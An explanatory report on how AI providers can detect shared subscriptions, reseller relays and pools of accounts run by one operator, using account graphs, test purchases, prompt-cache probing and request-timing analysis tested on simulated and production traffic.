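The closest equivalent to the methods in the film and music research is to look at how much a credential's requests vary in language, subject and the code being worked on. Prompts contain much more information than star ratings, so separating people might be easier. But people also use models for more varied purposes than they use a music service. The same person might ask for help with a tax form in German, a Python program in English and a birthday poem in Turkish. *User identification within a shared account* (Wang, Yang and colleagues) used time as well as taste to separate television viewers.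 A provider could likewise check whether the German, English and Turkish requests come at different hours, though one person's work and home life would also produce that pattern.

### Ten agents or ten people?

Suppose a developer runs ten agents with one key, while ten people in four countries share another, and some of those people also run agents overnight. The figures are invented and cover one day.

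| Signal | One developer, ten agents | Ten people | Does it separate them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 3,000 | 3,000 | No |
| Most sessions at once | 10 | 10 | No |
| Hours with activity | 24 | 24 | No |
| Network locations | A flat and a rented server | Ten homes | Yes |
| Client programs | 1 | 5 | Somewhat |
| Unrelated projects | 2 | 17 | Yes |
| Languages of typed messages | 1 | 4 | Yes |
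| Typed messages | 60, with a seven-hour gap at night | 500, at all hours | Yes, if the provider can recognise typing |

The first three rows describe the amount of use, which is identical for the developer and the ten people. A limit on requests or sessions would therefore treat both cases the same way.

The provider can separate the two cases most clearly by combining the network and project rows. The developer's agents on the server work on the same two projects that are on the laptop, so the developer's graph has one connected group. The ten people share no projects or locations, so their graph has ten groups.

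This separation would disappear if the ten people bought access through a relay. All their requests would then come from one server, probably through one client program. The Adobe score gives an account with one location and one device a zero, the safest possible result. The provider would have only the content and any remaining signs of typing as evidence. The requests would still cover 17 unrelated projects in four languages, but the provider could see this only if it could read the text.

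Some honest developers would also look more like the ten people. A freelancer might use one key for eight clients, write in two languages and run agents on servers in three countries. The graph could then show eight or more groups. The freelancer would still sleep and could type only a limited number of messages, so the last row would be the best remaining evidence. But ten colleagues who shared one key for one project would form a single group, and the provider would probably miss them.

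### Why the signals suit subscriptions better than business keys

An API key lets software send requests for any number of people, while a film stream usually serves one viewer or a few people in the same room. Something is wrong if a streaming account has viewers in 30 cities, but a translation company's key may carry requests from users in that many cities simply because the company has many customers. The provider may see only the company's server, because the users connect to that server and not directly to the provider.

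The rules for consumer logins and business keys also differ. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid sharing a login, so strong evidence that a second person is using one is also strong evidence of a breach. For a business key, even an exact count of users wouldn't show whether the company is reselling access. The number of users mattered in SAP's contract because it priced the software by named user. API customers pay by the token, so when ten people share a key, the customer pays for all of their use.

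A subscription's fixed price, by contrast, gives the provider a financial reason to detect sharing. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) reflects this difference in pricing, since it raised weekly limits for personal and team plans but excluded enterprise seats billed by consumption. Team seats are closer to personal subscriptions because each is meant for a particular person.

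Even for subscriptions, the streaming comparison is imperfect. Netflix allows couples to share, so it can ignore the hardest cases. An AI company that allows only one person per login would have to use behaviour alone to distinguish two people who share an internet connection and perhaps a laptop. The film-rating test performed worst on people who lived together. A provider can reasonably look for subscriptions split among strangers, but trying to catch every couple would mean wrongly accusing many people who have varied interests.

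For a business key, the provider would learn more by checking whether the requests fit one product. A tutoring company's ten thousand pupils may write in many styles, but their requests probably include the same company instructions and mostly concern schoolwork. A reseller's customers use their own programs and instructions, and their requests may have nothing in common.

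## How can many accounts be traced to one operator?

One operator can run many accounts, each of which may look like a small, honest customer. A provider can link them by finding what they have in common, such as a payment card, a device or changes in behaviour on the same day.

### The account graph

Investigators can arrange this evidence as a graph. Each account is a node, and two accounts get a link if they share a card, a device identifier, a network address or an unusual piece of request metadata. How much a link proves depends on how many other accounts have the same detail. A simple way to weight it is

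link weight = log₁₀(all accounts ÷ accounts with the shared detail)

At a provider with a million accounts, a detail found on 10,000 of them gets a weight of 2, and a detail found on ten gets a weight of 5. Each extra point means an unrelated account is ten times less likely to share the detail.

Suppose the provider has confirmed that account A belongs to a reseller. A becomes the seed account, the starting point for finding the rest of the reseller's pool. The provider compares A with seven other accounts. The figures in this example are invented.

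| Shared detail | Accounts in the example | Accounts with it at the provider | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Device identifier | A, B, C | 3 | 5.5 |
| Payment card | B, H | 2 | 5.7 |
| Mobile carrier's address | C, D, E, F | 20,000 | 1.7 |
| Email domain | F, G | 250,000 | 0.6 |

If the provider counts every link equally, it puts all eight accounts in one group, along with the carrier's other customers. Mobile carriers often put thousands of phones behind one public IP address, so a shared address is almost no evidence that C is connected to D, E or F. If the provider ignores links below 4, only A, B, C and H remain. The device link is strong evidence, because only three accounts in a million have that identifier and one of them is a confirmed reseller's.

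Even a very rare link doesn't prove that two accounts have the same operator. Suppose account H belongs to an honest customer whose card the reseller stole and used to pay for B. The shared card is a real link, but banning the whole group would punish the victim of the theft. H's other records might show that the reseller doesn't run it. The account could be three years old and have its own devices, while the reseller opened A, B and C in the same week. This situation is probably common, since Anthropic reports that the relays behind distillation campaigns use stolen cards and stolen API keys as well as false identities.

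Accounts correctly linked to one operator can also belong to an honest company. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested a legitimate company that spread one queue of jobs over ten of its own keys, because its traffic looks exactly like a campaign's. The agency in the first section pays for a dozen clients' accounts with one card, so those accounts would also form a tight group. In both cases, the provider would be wrong to conclude that the operator is abusive, even though one operator does run the accounts.

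Weak links between accounts can add up. Three details that each occur on one account in a hundred would together score 6 if they were independent, but details such as those given at sign-up often aren't.

The formula also gives too little weight to details shared by the largest pools of accounts. If an operator pays for 5,000 accounts with one card, the card's weight falls to 2.3, below the cut-off, although no ordinary customer does this. A proxy address behind 20,000 false accounts would get the same weight as the mobile carrier's address. The provider therefore has to compare each count with what is normal for that type of detail, because a carrier's address may legitimately appear on thousands of accounts, while an honest customer's card seldom appears on more than a few.

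Errors accumulate as the search moves away from the seed. If 95% of accepted links are correct, a chain of three links is entirely correct about 86% of the time and a chain of five about 77%. A provider can limit these errors by stopping after two or three steps and by checking whether a group depends on a single link. In the example, only the card link connects H to the group, which is a reason to review H separately.

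### Accounts that act in step

Social networks had to find large groups of fake accounts well before AI providers did. Operators often use fake accounts to fill paid orders, such as thousands of "likes" for a page within a few days. Accounts used for several of these orders end up liking the same pages at about the same times, even if they share no device or payment card.

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) searches Facebook for groups of at least *n* accounts that all liked at least *m* of the same pages, with each page's likes falling inside a short time window. It allows a few exceptions, so an account can miss one of the pages and still belong. Checking every possible group would take far too long, so the method starts from a guess about the pages and times, finds the accounts that fit, adjusts the times to suit those accounts, and repeats until the group stops changing. Facebook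 used it on a network of more than a billion people and billions of likes.

Requiring accounts to have several liked pages in common protects honest users from being flagged. Millions of strangers may like a singer's page on the day an album comes out, but few of them will also like the same obscure restaurant and phone shop within the same few hours.

SynchroTrap, which Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) describe in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, compares accounts in pairs. Two actions match if they involve the same object, such as a page or an IP address, at about the same time. The similarity of two accounts is then

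similarity = matching actions ÷ all distinct actions by either account

If two accounts each take ten actions and eight of them match, their similarity is the 8 shared actions divided by the 12 distinct ones, or 0.67. The system adds up these comparisons over days and groups accounts whose similarity stays high.

In one month at Facebook and Instagram, the detector found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. It covered five kinds of action, with precision of at least 99% for each. Logins, the kind closest to API use, produced 321 of the campaigns and about 564,000 accounts. Precision doesn't reflect the accounts a detector misses, and this one would have missed an operator whose accounts acted at unrelated times.

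For API accounts, the shared events might be sign-up dates, claims of the same promotional credit or the first use of a new model. In one of Anthropic's February cases, Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers also try a new model on its first day, so the provider would have to require several such coincidences, as CopyCatch does.

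The pattern may reverse over shorter periods. Khilar points out that detectors of this kind look for accounts that act at the same moments, but a fixed number of programs sharing many keys will use the keys in turn. Accounts in a pool could therefore be opened, switch models and stop sending requests together over weeks, yet rarely be busy in the same second (the next section covers request timing).

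### Why trust doesn't spread between API accounts

A different approach uses friendships. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Online Social Services*, present SybilRank, which assumes that fake accounts befriend one another easily but persuade relatively few real people to accept them. The provider of the network gives some trust to a few users whom it has checked by hand. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends:

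new trust of an account = sum over its friends of (friend's trust ÷ friend's number of friends)

The process stops after a small number of rounds, roughly the logarithm of the number of users. By then trust has spread well among the real users, but little has reached the fakes because few friendships connect the two groups. The system then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that accounts don't rank high just for having many friends. It sends the lowest-ranked accounts to human reviewers.

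The researchers tested it at Tuenti, a Spanish social network with about 11 million users. Roughly 90% of the 200,000 accounts it ranked lowest deserved suspension, compared with about 5% of the accounts that Tuenti inspected because other users had reported them.

An AI provider can't copy this directly, because API customers don't befriend one another. Most honest accounts share no card or device with anyone, so they have no links that could pass trust to them. In the eight-account example, G would end up with no trust, just as a fake account would. A friendship is also a little evidence that another person trusts the account holder, whereas a shared card usually means that one person pays for both accounts.

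The provider could reverse the method and use the same arithmetic to spread suspicion outward from confirmed resellers. Common details would carry little weight, because an address shared by 20,000 accounts would pass only a tiny amount of suspicion to each. But H would receive a lot of suspicion, because the reseller stole H's card.

### Finding the first account

Automatic content checks provide some seeds for a search, but Khilar notes that they catch only the accounts whose questions give them away, usually a minority of a pool.

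A more direct method is to buy access from the reseller. An investigator who works for the provider can buy a small amount, send a request containing a long random string, and search the provider's logs for it. The account on which the string arrives is supplying the reseller's relay. If that account has zero data retention, the provider has to watch for the string as the request comes in. Access is often cheap. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) ranks 49 relays by price, and the ten cheapest sell at median discounts of 94 to 98%. One advertised package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 renminbi, about $60.

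One purchase reveals one account, but further requests may reveal more. If a relay picks at random among *M* accounts, then *n* test requests will reach about

*M* × (1 − (1 − 1/*M*)ⁿ)

different accounts. For a pool of 200 accounts, 300 requests would reach about 156. At 1,000 tokens each and an official price of $5 per million, those requests would cost $1.50 from the provider and about nine cents at a 94% discount.

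Two batches of tests also give an estimate of the pool's size, by the method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose the first batch reaches 60 accounts and the second reaches 60, 20 of which were also in the first. The first batch then covered about a third of the pool, so the pool contains about 180 accounts. If the operator replaced accounts between the batches, fewer will match and the estimate will be too high.

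How well this works depends on the relay's software. In KeyPooling, the study of relays described in the first section, Sun and colleagues found that three of five open-source gateways select a credential separately for each request. This is ideal for an investigator because repeated requests can reach different accounts. Hou and colleagues examined a project that uses the first account with enough quota left, so a test buyer would keep reaching the same account until its quota ran out.

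A test purchase can also mislead. If the relay substitutes another company's model, the test string never reaches the provider. If the relay buys access from another reseller or an honest router, the log shows that supplier's account. If the relay uses a stolen key, the seed account belongs to a victim. The provider should establish who controls the seed account before searching for accounts linked to it.

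### Marks in films, prompts and answers

Streaming companies face a related problem when they try to identify which subscriber leaked a pirated film. One common method is to prepare two versions of each short segment that look identical to a viewer but differ slightly in the data. Each subscriber receives a different sequence of the two versions. Twenty segments allow 2²⁰ sequences, just over a million, and the sequence in the pirated copy points to the subscriber. Real systems use longer sequences because pirates compress the film, cut it or mix copies from several subscribers.

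A test purchase needs a much simpler mark. The investigator puts a random string into a request, and the provider finds it in its own log moments later. The investigator doesn't have to hide the string, though an operator who noticed odd requests might drop the investigator as a customer.

Researchers have used marked prompts to trace leaks elsewhere in the supply chain. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services over several months. Each prompt contained a unique web address and a fake Amazon cloud key for an empty account. If anyone tried the key, Dragos could tell which prompt they had read. At least three AI providers showed signs of a leak. In November 2026 OpenRouter removed three providers from its service and withdrew the zero-retention label from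 125 of its model endpoints. It is now adapting the method for continuous testing.

The fake keys work only if a thief tries to use them, so seeing no attempts doesn't prove that a company is safe. But they show what happens to a prompt after the sender can no longer see it, which a test purchase can't do.

Harvested answers are the closest parallel to pirated films. A provider that obtained a collection of transcripts like the one SenseTime bought could search its logs for the answers. A few hundred words from a model are nearly always unique, so a match would usually identify the account that received the answer, even without a hidden mark. A mark would help only if the provider had not kept the text, and it would have to survive rewording in an answer that contains far less data than a film.

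### Leaks and tips

Operators sometimes reveal details of their own infrastructure. Anthropic reports that one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates revealed his server's address, several tokens for his Telegram bots and a proxy with its password written into the settings. A relay's settings could be even more useful, because they may list every credential in the pool. Hou and colleagues found that 298 of the 1,588 routes they traced through free-access software could import and store credentials.

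Public code shows how such software behaves, which may help a provider recognise it, but not who runs it. Hou and colleagues reported all 513 projects to GitHub and told the 64 affected services where in the code each project connects to them. They also recommended watching for coordinated use of free allowances across accounts.

The seed, or first lead, may come from another company that has seen the same operator. Even if that company can't name an account, its tip is useful because a payment card or proxy address it shares may match an account elsewhere.

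### What prompt caches reveal about relays

Outside researchers can't search a provider's logs, but they have used prompt caches to find out which customers share an account. A cached prompt produces a faster response, so users who share a cache can learn that somebody else has sent the same text. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) found seven providers, including OpenAI, that shared caches among all their users. Providers then stopped sharing caches between accounts, according to *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026).

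*CacheProbe* (2026) found that OpenRouter customers behind one relay account still share a cache. Sun and colleagues then examined OpenRouter more widely, selecting 28 closed models from its most-used list in the week to 1 August 2026. For 12 of them, one customer could detect text that another had sent. These 12 accounted for about a third of the 28 models' token volume. One model showed no sharing, 11 gave inconclusive results, and four were not tested.

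A further experiment ruled out the possibility that the provider was still sharing its cache with everyone. On one route, the researchers saw sharing in all five trials when OpenRouter supplied the credential and in none of five when each customer brought their own key, a clear difference despite the small number of trials.

They also tested independent relays. Three of the four relays whose software they could identify showed sharing, as did two others whose software they could not identify. At two of these relays, sharing appeared in only some tests, two of nine valid tests at one and one of eight at the other. A relay that moves customers among several accounts could produce such results, because two customers would only sometimes be assigned to the same account.

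CacheTracer (Ji, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the resellers' own supply chain. According to Hou and colleagues' summary, it uses caches to infer hidden dependencies among API resellers. Two brands with different websites and prices may draw on the same source, so a provider that shut down one brand's supply might disable several brands.

A positive result shows that two requests reached the same cache, but it does not identify the account. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the cached text may have expired or the request may have taken another route. Sharing is not evidence of abuse, because authorised routers also pool customers.

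The method adds little for a provider, which can already make a test purchase and use its log to identify the account behind it. It is more useful to people without access to the log. A company that feared a relay was running on its stolen key could check whether a distinctive prompt from its account appeared in the relay's cache. Researchers could map connections between resellers without any provider's help.

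The method may not last, because the leak it relies on also exposes customers' prompts. Sun and Xiao built a system that lets all requests share one cache but delays a response whenever its speed would reveal text from outside the request's own group. It also adjusts the reported token counts and the bill to match. On an unprotected system, a test of response times could separate cached from uncached text almost perfectly, scoring up to 0.98 on a scale where 0 is guessing. With the protection, it scored at most 0.07. If providers adopted such a system, it would protect customers' privacy but also prevent outside investigators from using this method to examine the relays. The providers' own logs would be unaffected.

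### The links that worked for Anthropic

Anthropic's disclosures identify the links that have led to real operators. They show both whether one operator runs the accounts and which organisation is behind them, two questions that are easy to confuse.

| Case | Evidence that connected the accounts or their traffic | Evidence that pointed to who was behind them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, February 2026 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns, coordinated timing | Request metadata, traced to particular researchers |
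| Moonshot, February 2026 | Request metadata | Metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax, February 2026 | Infrastructure and request metadata | Timing that matched the company's product plans |
| Relay used for orthopoxvirus work | Operator's logins through proxies shared with a banned account farm | No organisation named |
| Dating apps | A common proxy server in the United States | Accounts held by the studio's employees |

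Request metadata appears in all three February cases, in which Anthropic also compared IP addresses, but shared payment methods appear in only one. This is roughly what one would expect if operators are most careful about the details they know a provider checks at sign-up. The accounts in Alibaba's first pool used disposable emails, virtual cards and residential proxies, which would leave few of the usual links in an account graph, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it still found the accounts.

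In the orthopoxvirus case, someone created the account with a random email address shortly before using it, and its requests came through anonymous American servers. But the operator had to sign in to manage the account, and those logins went through proxies that a banned farm had also used. Other operators may be exposed in the same way. A relay can have dozens of customers, but only a few people create its keys and pay its bills, so management logins may reveal more about the operator than thousands of API requests do.

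Moonshot's accounts were harder to recognise as one campaign because they were of several types and reached Claude by different routes. Subscriptions, API accounts and cloud accounts have different records, so the provider may have few details to compare across all of them. Some of the information linking the accounts may also be in a cloud company's records.

Even a complete graph might lead to the wrong party. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so shared cards and proxies would identify only the relay that ran the accounts. To identify the labs, Anthropic needed something the labs themselves had put into the requests. Anthropic says it tries to attribute relay accounts to an organisation before acting, instead of banning them one at a time, so that it can act against the whole operation.

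These cases show that metadata and management logins can expose an operator, but they don't show how reliably, because they are a selection of successes. Anthropic doesn't say how many honest accounts it wrongly linked to a campaign, or how often each kind of link failed to identify an operator.

### Sharing evidence between companies

No company sees the whole graph, so providers exchange indicators (details such as addresses, domains and card data that may help others recognise the same operator). Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud companies and authorities. In the dating-app case, it told other labs what it had found about the studio's use of their models, and sent Apple and Google details of the apps' publishers and how the apps evaded review. It also published the operation's web domains, app names and one IP address, which it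 said it had observed in April 2026.

The date is useful because addresses get reassigned, so a proxy address from April may belong to a family in December. A recipient also needs to know how many accounts share an indicator. If one provider passed on the mobile carrier's address from the eight-account example without that number, several other providers might block 20,000 honest people.

Privacy law limits what companies can share. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation generally treats email addresses, and often IP addresses, as personal data. Preventing fraud can be a valid reason to use them, but a company must share only what it needs to and weigh the effect on the people concerned. The regulation sets stricter rules for data about criminal offences, which might apply to a shared list of people suspected of using stolen cards. Scrambling the data doesn't remove the problem,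 because a computer can run every possible phone number through the same function and see which one matches.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts when the services it covers may disclose the contents of messages. It also restricts when they may voluntarily give account records to the government, with exceptions for emergencies and for protecting the service, but is more permissive about giving those records to private companies. A provider may therefore find it easier to tell a competitor which addresses a reseller used than to give prompts to the police without a legal order. However, Congress wrote the law in 1986, and its categories don't obviously fit a conversation with an AI model.

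The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share indicators of cyber threats. They must first remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. Stolen API keys fit this law well, but resale fits less well because the law's definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms. The protection can lapse, as it did for several weeks in late 2025 before Congress renewed the law.

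Without that protection, antitrust law is a concern because the companies exchanging names would be direct competitors. Telling a rival that a certain proxy carried stolen keys is fairly safe, but agreeing with a rival to refuse a particular customer is riskier, especially if that customer is a router or reseller that competes with both of them. The federal bill that would create a confidential reporting channel through the Commerce Department might reduce this risk, but companies that had acted on a mistaken report would still need a way to learn of the error.

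## What does the timing of requests reveal?

An account graph depends on details that accounts share, and the accounts in some pools share very few. But one program usually sends all of a pool's requests and assigns a key to each. How it assigns them affects when each key is busy, even if every prompt is harmless and every account has its own card and proxy.

Khilar, an independent researcher, studied this effect in a November 2026 paper and uses the term "dispatcher" for the part of the program that chooses keys. The method requires only a record of which account sent each request, when the request arrived and when the answer finished. A provider that keeps those times could therefore use the method on customers with zero data retention.

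Real operators seem to use dispatchers. In February Anthropic wrote that coordinated timing across DeepSeek's accounts suggested "load balancing", or spreading work over many accounts to get more done. Zhipu rotated its requests through 273 accounts, according to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026).

### Why a pool's keys take turns

Most scripts wait for one answer before they send the next request. Khilar calls each such loop a worker. Suppose an operator runs eight workers over 40 keys. At most eight requests can be in progress at once, and when a worker finishes on one key, it soon starts again on another. Each key switches between busy and idle irregularly, but the total number of requests in progress across all 40 keys hardly changes. If 40 unrelated customers held those keys, nothing would keep the total steady.

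The occupancy ratio, *R*, measures this steadiness. A request is "in flight" from its arrival until the end of its answer, and

*R* = Var(total requests in flight) ÷ sum of Var(requests in flight on each key)

where Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

Suppose two keys are each busy half the time. If they belong to unrelated customers, their variances add and *R* is 1. If one worker is always using one key or the other, the total is always one request, so its variance is zero and *R* is 0. If both keys are always busy at the same moments, the total is either zero or two, and *R* is 2.

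For the eight workers, assume that each has a request in flight 80% of the time and picks one of the 40 keys at random. A given worker is then using a given key 2% of the time. The variances are

total: 8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.28

all 40 keys added together: 40 × 8 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 6.27

so *R* is 1.28 ÷ 6.27, or about 0.2. The total typically strays from its average of 6.4 by only about 1.1 requests. With 40 unrelated customers whose keys were individually just as changeable, it would stray by about 2.5.

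For workers that are busy a fraction *p* of the time over *M* keys, the general formula is

*R* = (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*/*M*)

The number of workers cancels out, so a large operation doesn't stand out more than a small one. An operation is easier to spot when its workers are busier. If the eight workers were busy 95% of the time, *R* would fall to about 0.05.

Unrelated customers can push the ratio the other way, because many of them are active during the same working hours. To remove these slow changes in activity, Khilar also divides the record into short blocks, often of 20 seconds, and subtracts each block's average.

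### The wave, the hand-offs and the number of workers

A common type of dispatcher goes through its keys in order, and all the workers share one counter. With 40 keys, the first request uses key 1, the next uses key 2, and the counter returns to key 1 after key 40. The busy keys are therefore always near one another on the list, and this group moves steadily along it.

If the pool sends two requests a second and each answer takes three seconds, six more requests start while one answer is still arriving. Each key is therefore often busy at the same time as the six or so keys on either side of it, but rarely at the same time as a key 20 places away. Khilar derived a formula for how strongly two keys' activity should be correlated at each distance, using only the pool's own answer lengths and delays. On live data, the formula's typical error was 0.015 to 0.020, on a scale where 1 is perfect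 correlation.

The provider can work out the order of the operator's list by placing keys with the most similar activity next to each other. An investigator who recovers the list can tell which keys are probably in the same settings file, and may be able to predict which keys the operator's requests will move to after a ban.

The wave can also make *R* misleading when a provider examines only part of a pool. In a pilot run, *R* was 2.58 for a group of neighbouring keys because they were active at the same times, while randomly chosen keys from the same pool alternated as expected.

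In some programs, each worker goes through the list of keys independently. When an answer ends on key 12, that worker sends its next request on key 13, so the same key usually follows each one. Other programs stay on a key until the provider refuses a request for exceeding the rate limit, and then switch. The provider knows exactly when it refused the request, so it can check whether requests start unusually often on another key in the group within the next 0.3 seconds. In Khilar's live test, the number of such starts was 20 to 55 standard deviations above the expected number.

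Investigators can also use the timestamps to estimate how many workers a pool has. If each worker takes four seconds per request, including a short pause after the answer, and the pool sends two requests a second, it has about eight workers. In 13 of 14 trials with steadily busy pools, this estimate was within half a worker of the true number, and in the other it was off by about one. The estimate could help an investigator distinguish a small script from a large relay that uses the same number of accounts.

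### Growing a pool from seed accounts

The ratio describes a group of keys, so the provider first needs a group to examine. In most investigations it will have a few accounts to start from, found through a test purchase, a shared payment card or a content alarm. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), a content alarm flagged only 12 to 31% of a planted campaign's accounts but was nearly always right about those it flagged.

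To find the rest, the provider compares every other active account with the seed accounts in three ways. It checks whether the account tends to be busy when the seed accounts are idle, as it would be if the keys were used in turn. It counts how often a request on the account starts within a second of an answer ending on a seed account, or the reverse. It also checks whether the account and the seed accounts are busy at the same times.

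The best comparison depends on the dispatcher, and the provider doesn't know which dispatcher the operator uses. It can choose a comparison by hiding one seed account at a time and checking which comparison ranks the hidden account highest. It then ranks all the other accounts by that comparison. This needs no labelled examples apart from the seed accounts.

Khilar scores these rankings by AUC ("area under the curve"), the measure also used in the film-rating test. Here, AUC is the probability that a random account from the pool ranks above a random unrelated one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

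### Live tests on a small server

Khilar ran the live tests on one graphics processor, using a half-billion-parameter language model, which is tiny by current standards. The traffic came from 400 simulated people with one key each and from pools of up to 40 keys, controlled by several kinds of dispatcher. Most runs lasted about 40 minutes. The table gives some results from a run on a lightly loaded server.

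| Group | Keys | *R* | Workers (estimated) | Workers (actual) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campaign choosing keys at random | 40 | 0.096 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Campaign with one shared rotation | 40 | 0.122 | 12.1 | 12 |
| Campaign with a rotation for each worker | 40 | 0.089 | 8.1 | 8 |
| Honest company choosing keys at random | 10 | 0.097 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Simulated people | 40 | 1.112 | none | none |

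The campaigns are easy to distinguish from the simulated people. The ratio for the campaign that chose keys at random was about 16 standard deviations below the average for random groups of people, but it was almost identical to the honest company's ratio.

A classifier with thresholds fixed beforehand correctly identified the type of dispatcher for all 12 groups in this run. It gave the company the same label as the campaign that chose keys at random, which was correct because both used the same type of dispatcher.

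In a second run, Khilar overloaded the server so heavily that it paused requests 48,789 times to free memory. The classifier still labelled 11 of 12 groups correctly. It made its one mistake because a slow server makes everyone's requests take longer at once, so unrelated keys are busy at the same moments. This raises *R*, so it can't make honest customers appear to take turns. A variant that uses only the start times of requests avoids the problem but is less sensitive.

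A third run used two copies of the model and limited each key to 15 requests a minute. Large providers run many copies of a model, and the way they distribute requests among them might have created false patterns, but random groups of simulated people still had an average ratio very close to 1. The run also included five dispatchers that Khilar had not used when setting the thresholds, and the classifier flagged all five.

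Finding the rest of a pool from 20% of its accounts worked well for four kinds of pool in this run: the honest company, a campaign that chose keys at random, one that assigned keys by task number, and one that sent each request on two keys and kept the faster answer. Within 20 minutes, the remaining accounts in these pools ranked at AUC 0.92 to 1.00 among 742 keys. Other kinds scored 0.64 to 0.81, and in an earlier run one kind did no better than chance. A shared rotation scored only 0.72 because each of its keys resembles its neighbours on the list rather than the pool as a whole.

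Even a high AUC can leave many innocent accounts near the top of the ranking. In the lightly loaded run, the AUC was 0.97 for the campaign that chose keys at random. But when Khilar took as many top-ranked accounts as the pool contained, only 72% of them belonged to the pool. The ranking was worse when the seed was contaminated, with the AUC falling by 0.05 to 0.15 when half the seed accounts were innocent.

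### Testing a suspected link with a deliberate delay

Timing records can suggest that two keys are related, but the pattern could still be a coincidence. To test this, the provider can secretly choose at random, with even odds, whether to delay the end of the answer to each request from a suspected group by 150 milliseconds. If one worker uses both keys, a delayed answer on the first key will also delay that worker's next request on the second. The delays should not affect the timing of requests on the second key if unrelated customers hold the keys.

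The provider can then reshuffle the record of heads and tails thousands of times and count how often chance produces an equally large effect. Because the provider tossed the coins itself, this test gives an exact probability without any assumptions about normal traffic.

In Khilar's live runs, the test linked separate halves of most pools whose workers moved between keys, at the lowest probability the number of reshuffles allowed. None of 50 groups of simulated people produced a probability below 1%. One pool that forwarded unrelated users' requests produced a low probability (0.15%) in the first run but not in two later ones, and Khilar does not explain why.

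The delay averages about 75 milliseconds per answer, since only half the answers are delayed. On the overloaded server, this added about 1% to the median answer time. Khilar recommends delaying only groups that are already under suspicion, partly because the test would otherwise slow honest customers' answers too. An operator who expects the test can easily weaken it, so it is more useful against ordinary software than against someone who has prepared for it.

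### Real conversations from WildChat

Simulated people may be more independent than real ones, so Khilar also tested for false alarms in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The test covered 1.96 million requests from 178,724 IP addresses over 387 days.

The data are a poor match for a provider's logs. They don't include the times when users sent their messages, so Khilar had to estimate the start times. They also have no account names, so Khilar treated each address as an account, although several people may share an address.

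Random groups of addresses had an average ratio of 0.98 over six-hour periods, and none fell below 0.85. Over one-hour periods, about 30% fell below it. Those groups contained no known pools, so an alarm set at 0.85 would have been useless on an hour of this data. The live campaigns in the table had ratios near 0.1, but an operator whose workers are often idle would be harder to distinguish from chance.

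WildChat also revealed a problem with how the method estimates chance. To measure how large a pattern could arise by accident, Khilar shifted each account's record by a random amount of time, which destroys any real connection between accounts. On real traffic, groups that should have been innocent crossed a strict threshold 2.3 times as often as this procedure predicted. Honest people's activity is also connected, for example by time zones and deadlines. Khilar concludes that a provider should set its thresholds from its own past traffic rather than from shifted records.

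### Three hours of production traffic

The most realistic test used a log from Chutes, a platform that serves mostly open models to developers. The log, published in *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026), covers 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 anonymised users over a year. Two of the researchers work at Chutes. Unlike WildChat, the log records when each request started and finished.

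Khilar used three separate hours of the log, adjusted the method on one, and stopped changing the code before looking at the other two. In each hour, between 1,611 and 3,069 accounts made at least ten requests. Nobody knows which of these accounts belonged to a campaign, so Khilar simulated 11 pools, using answer times from the same hour, and added their records to the log. The simulated requests never competed with real ones for the servers.

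Finding the rest of a pool from a seed of known accounts worked as well as in the live tests. Starting with 20% of a pool's accounts, the method separated the rest from unrelated accounts with an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00 within 20 minutes. This held for the same four kinds of pool in all three hours. At 0.94, an average account in the pool would still rank below 6% of the unrelated accounts, or about 180 in the busiest hour. A few accounts that ranked very badly may explain some of that average, but a provider that banned everyone near the top of the list would probably ban honest customers.

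The classifier gave 10 of the 11 planted pools the expected label in each hour, but the expected label for two of the 11 was "none", so this score overstates how many pools it detected. Timing can't distinguish some pools from independent customers, because the pools' requests start and finish just as independent customers' would.

False alarms were fairly rare. The classifier flagged at most 1 of every 200 random groups of lightly used accounts, and 1 to 8 of every 200 groups of busier ones. However, in one of the hours reserved for testing, 4% of the busier groups exceeded the separate threshold for detecting rotations, when Khilar had predicted at most 1%. Some of these alarms may have been correct, because random groups sometimes included members of a real rotation.

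### Rotations among real accounts

Khilar also searched all the accounts without a seed, looking for the wave that a shared rotation produces. In the hour used for development, this search found 46 real accounts. Each had completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to the same model.

The request counts independently support this finding. If someone had assigned requests to the 46 accounts at random, with an average of about 187 each, roughly a third of the accounts would have been more than 14 requests away from the average. None was more than a few away, which is how evenly a rotating counter would distribute them.

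The planned search found no groups in the other two hours. Khilar later searched only the busier accounts and found several more groups, including a second relay with 56 accounts. The table lists the four clearest groups from all three hours.

| Accounts | Requests completed by each in the hour | Models used | Found by | Classifier's label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 46 | 183 to 191 | Almost always one | Planned search | Relay with a shared rotation |
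| 56 | 167 to 175 | Almost always one | Later search | Relay with a shared rotation |
| 12 | 1,188 to 1,222 | 10 | Later search | A rotation for each worker |
| 16 | 273 | 16, one for each account | Later search | Busy at the same moments |

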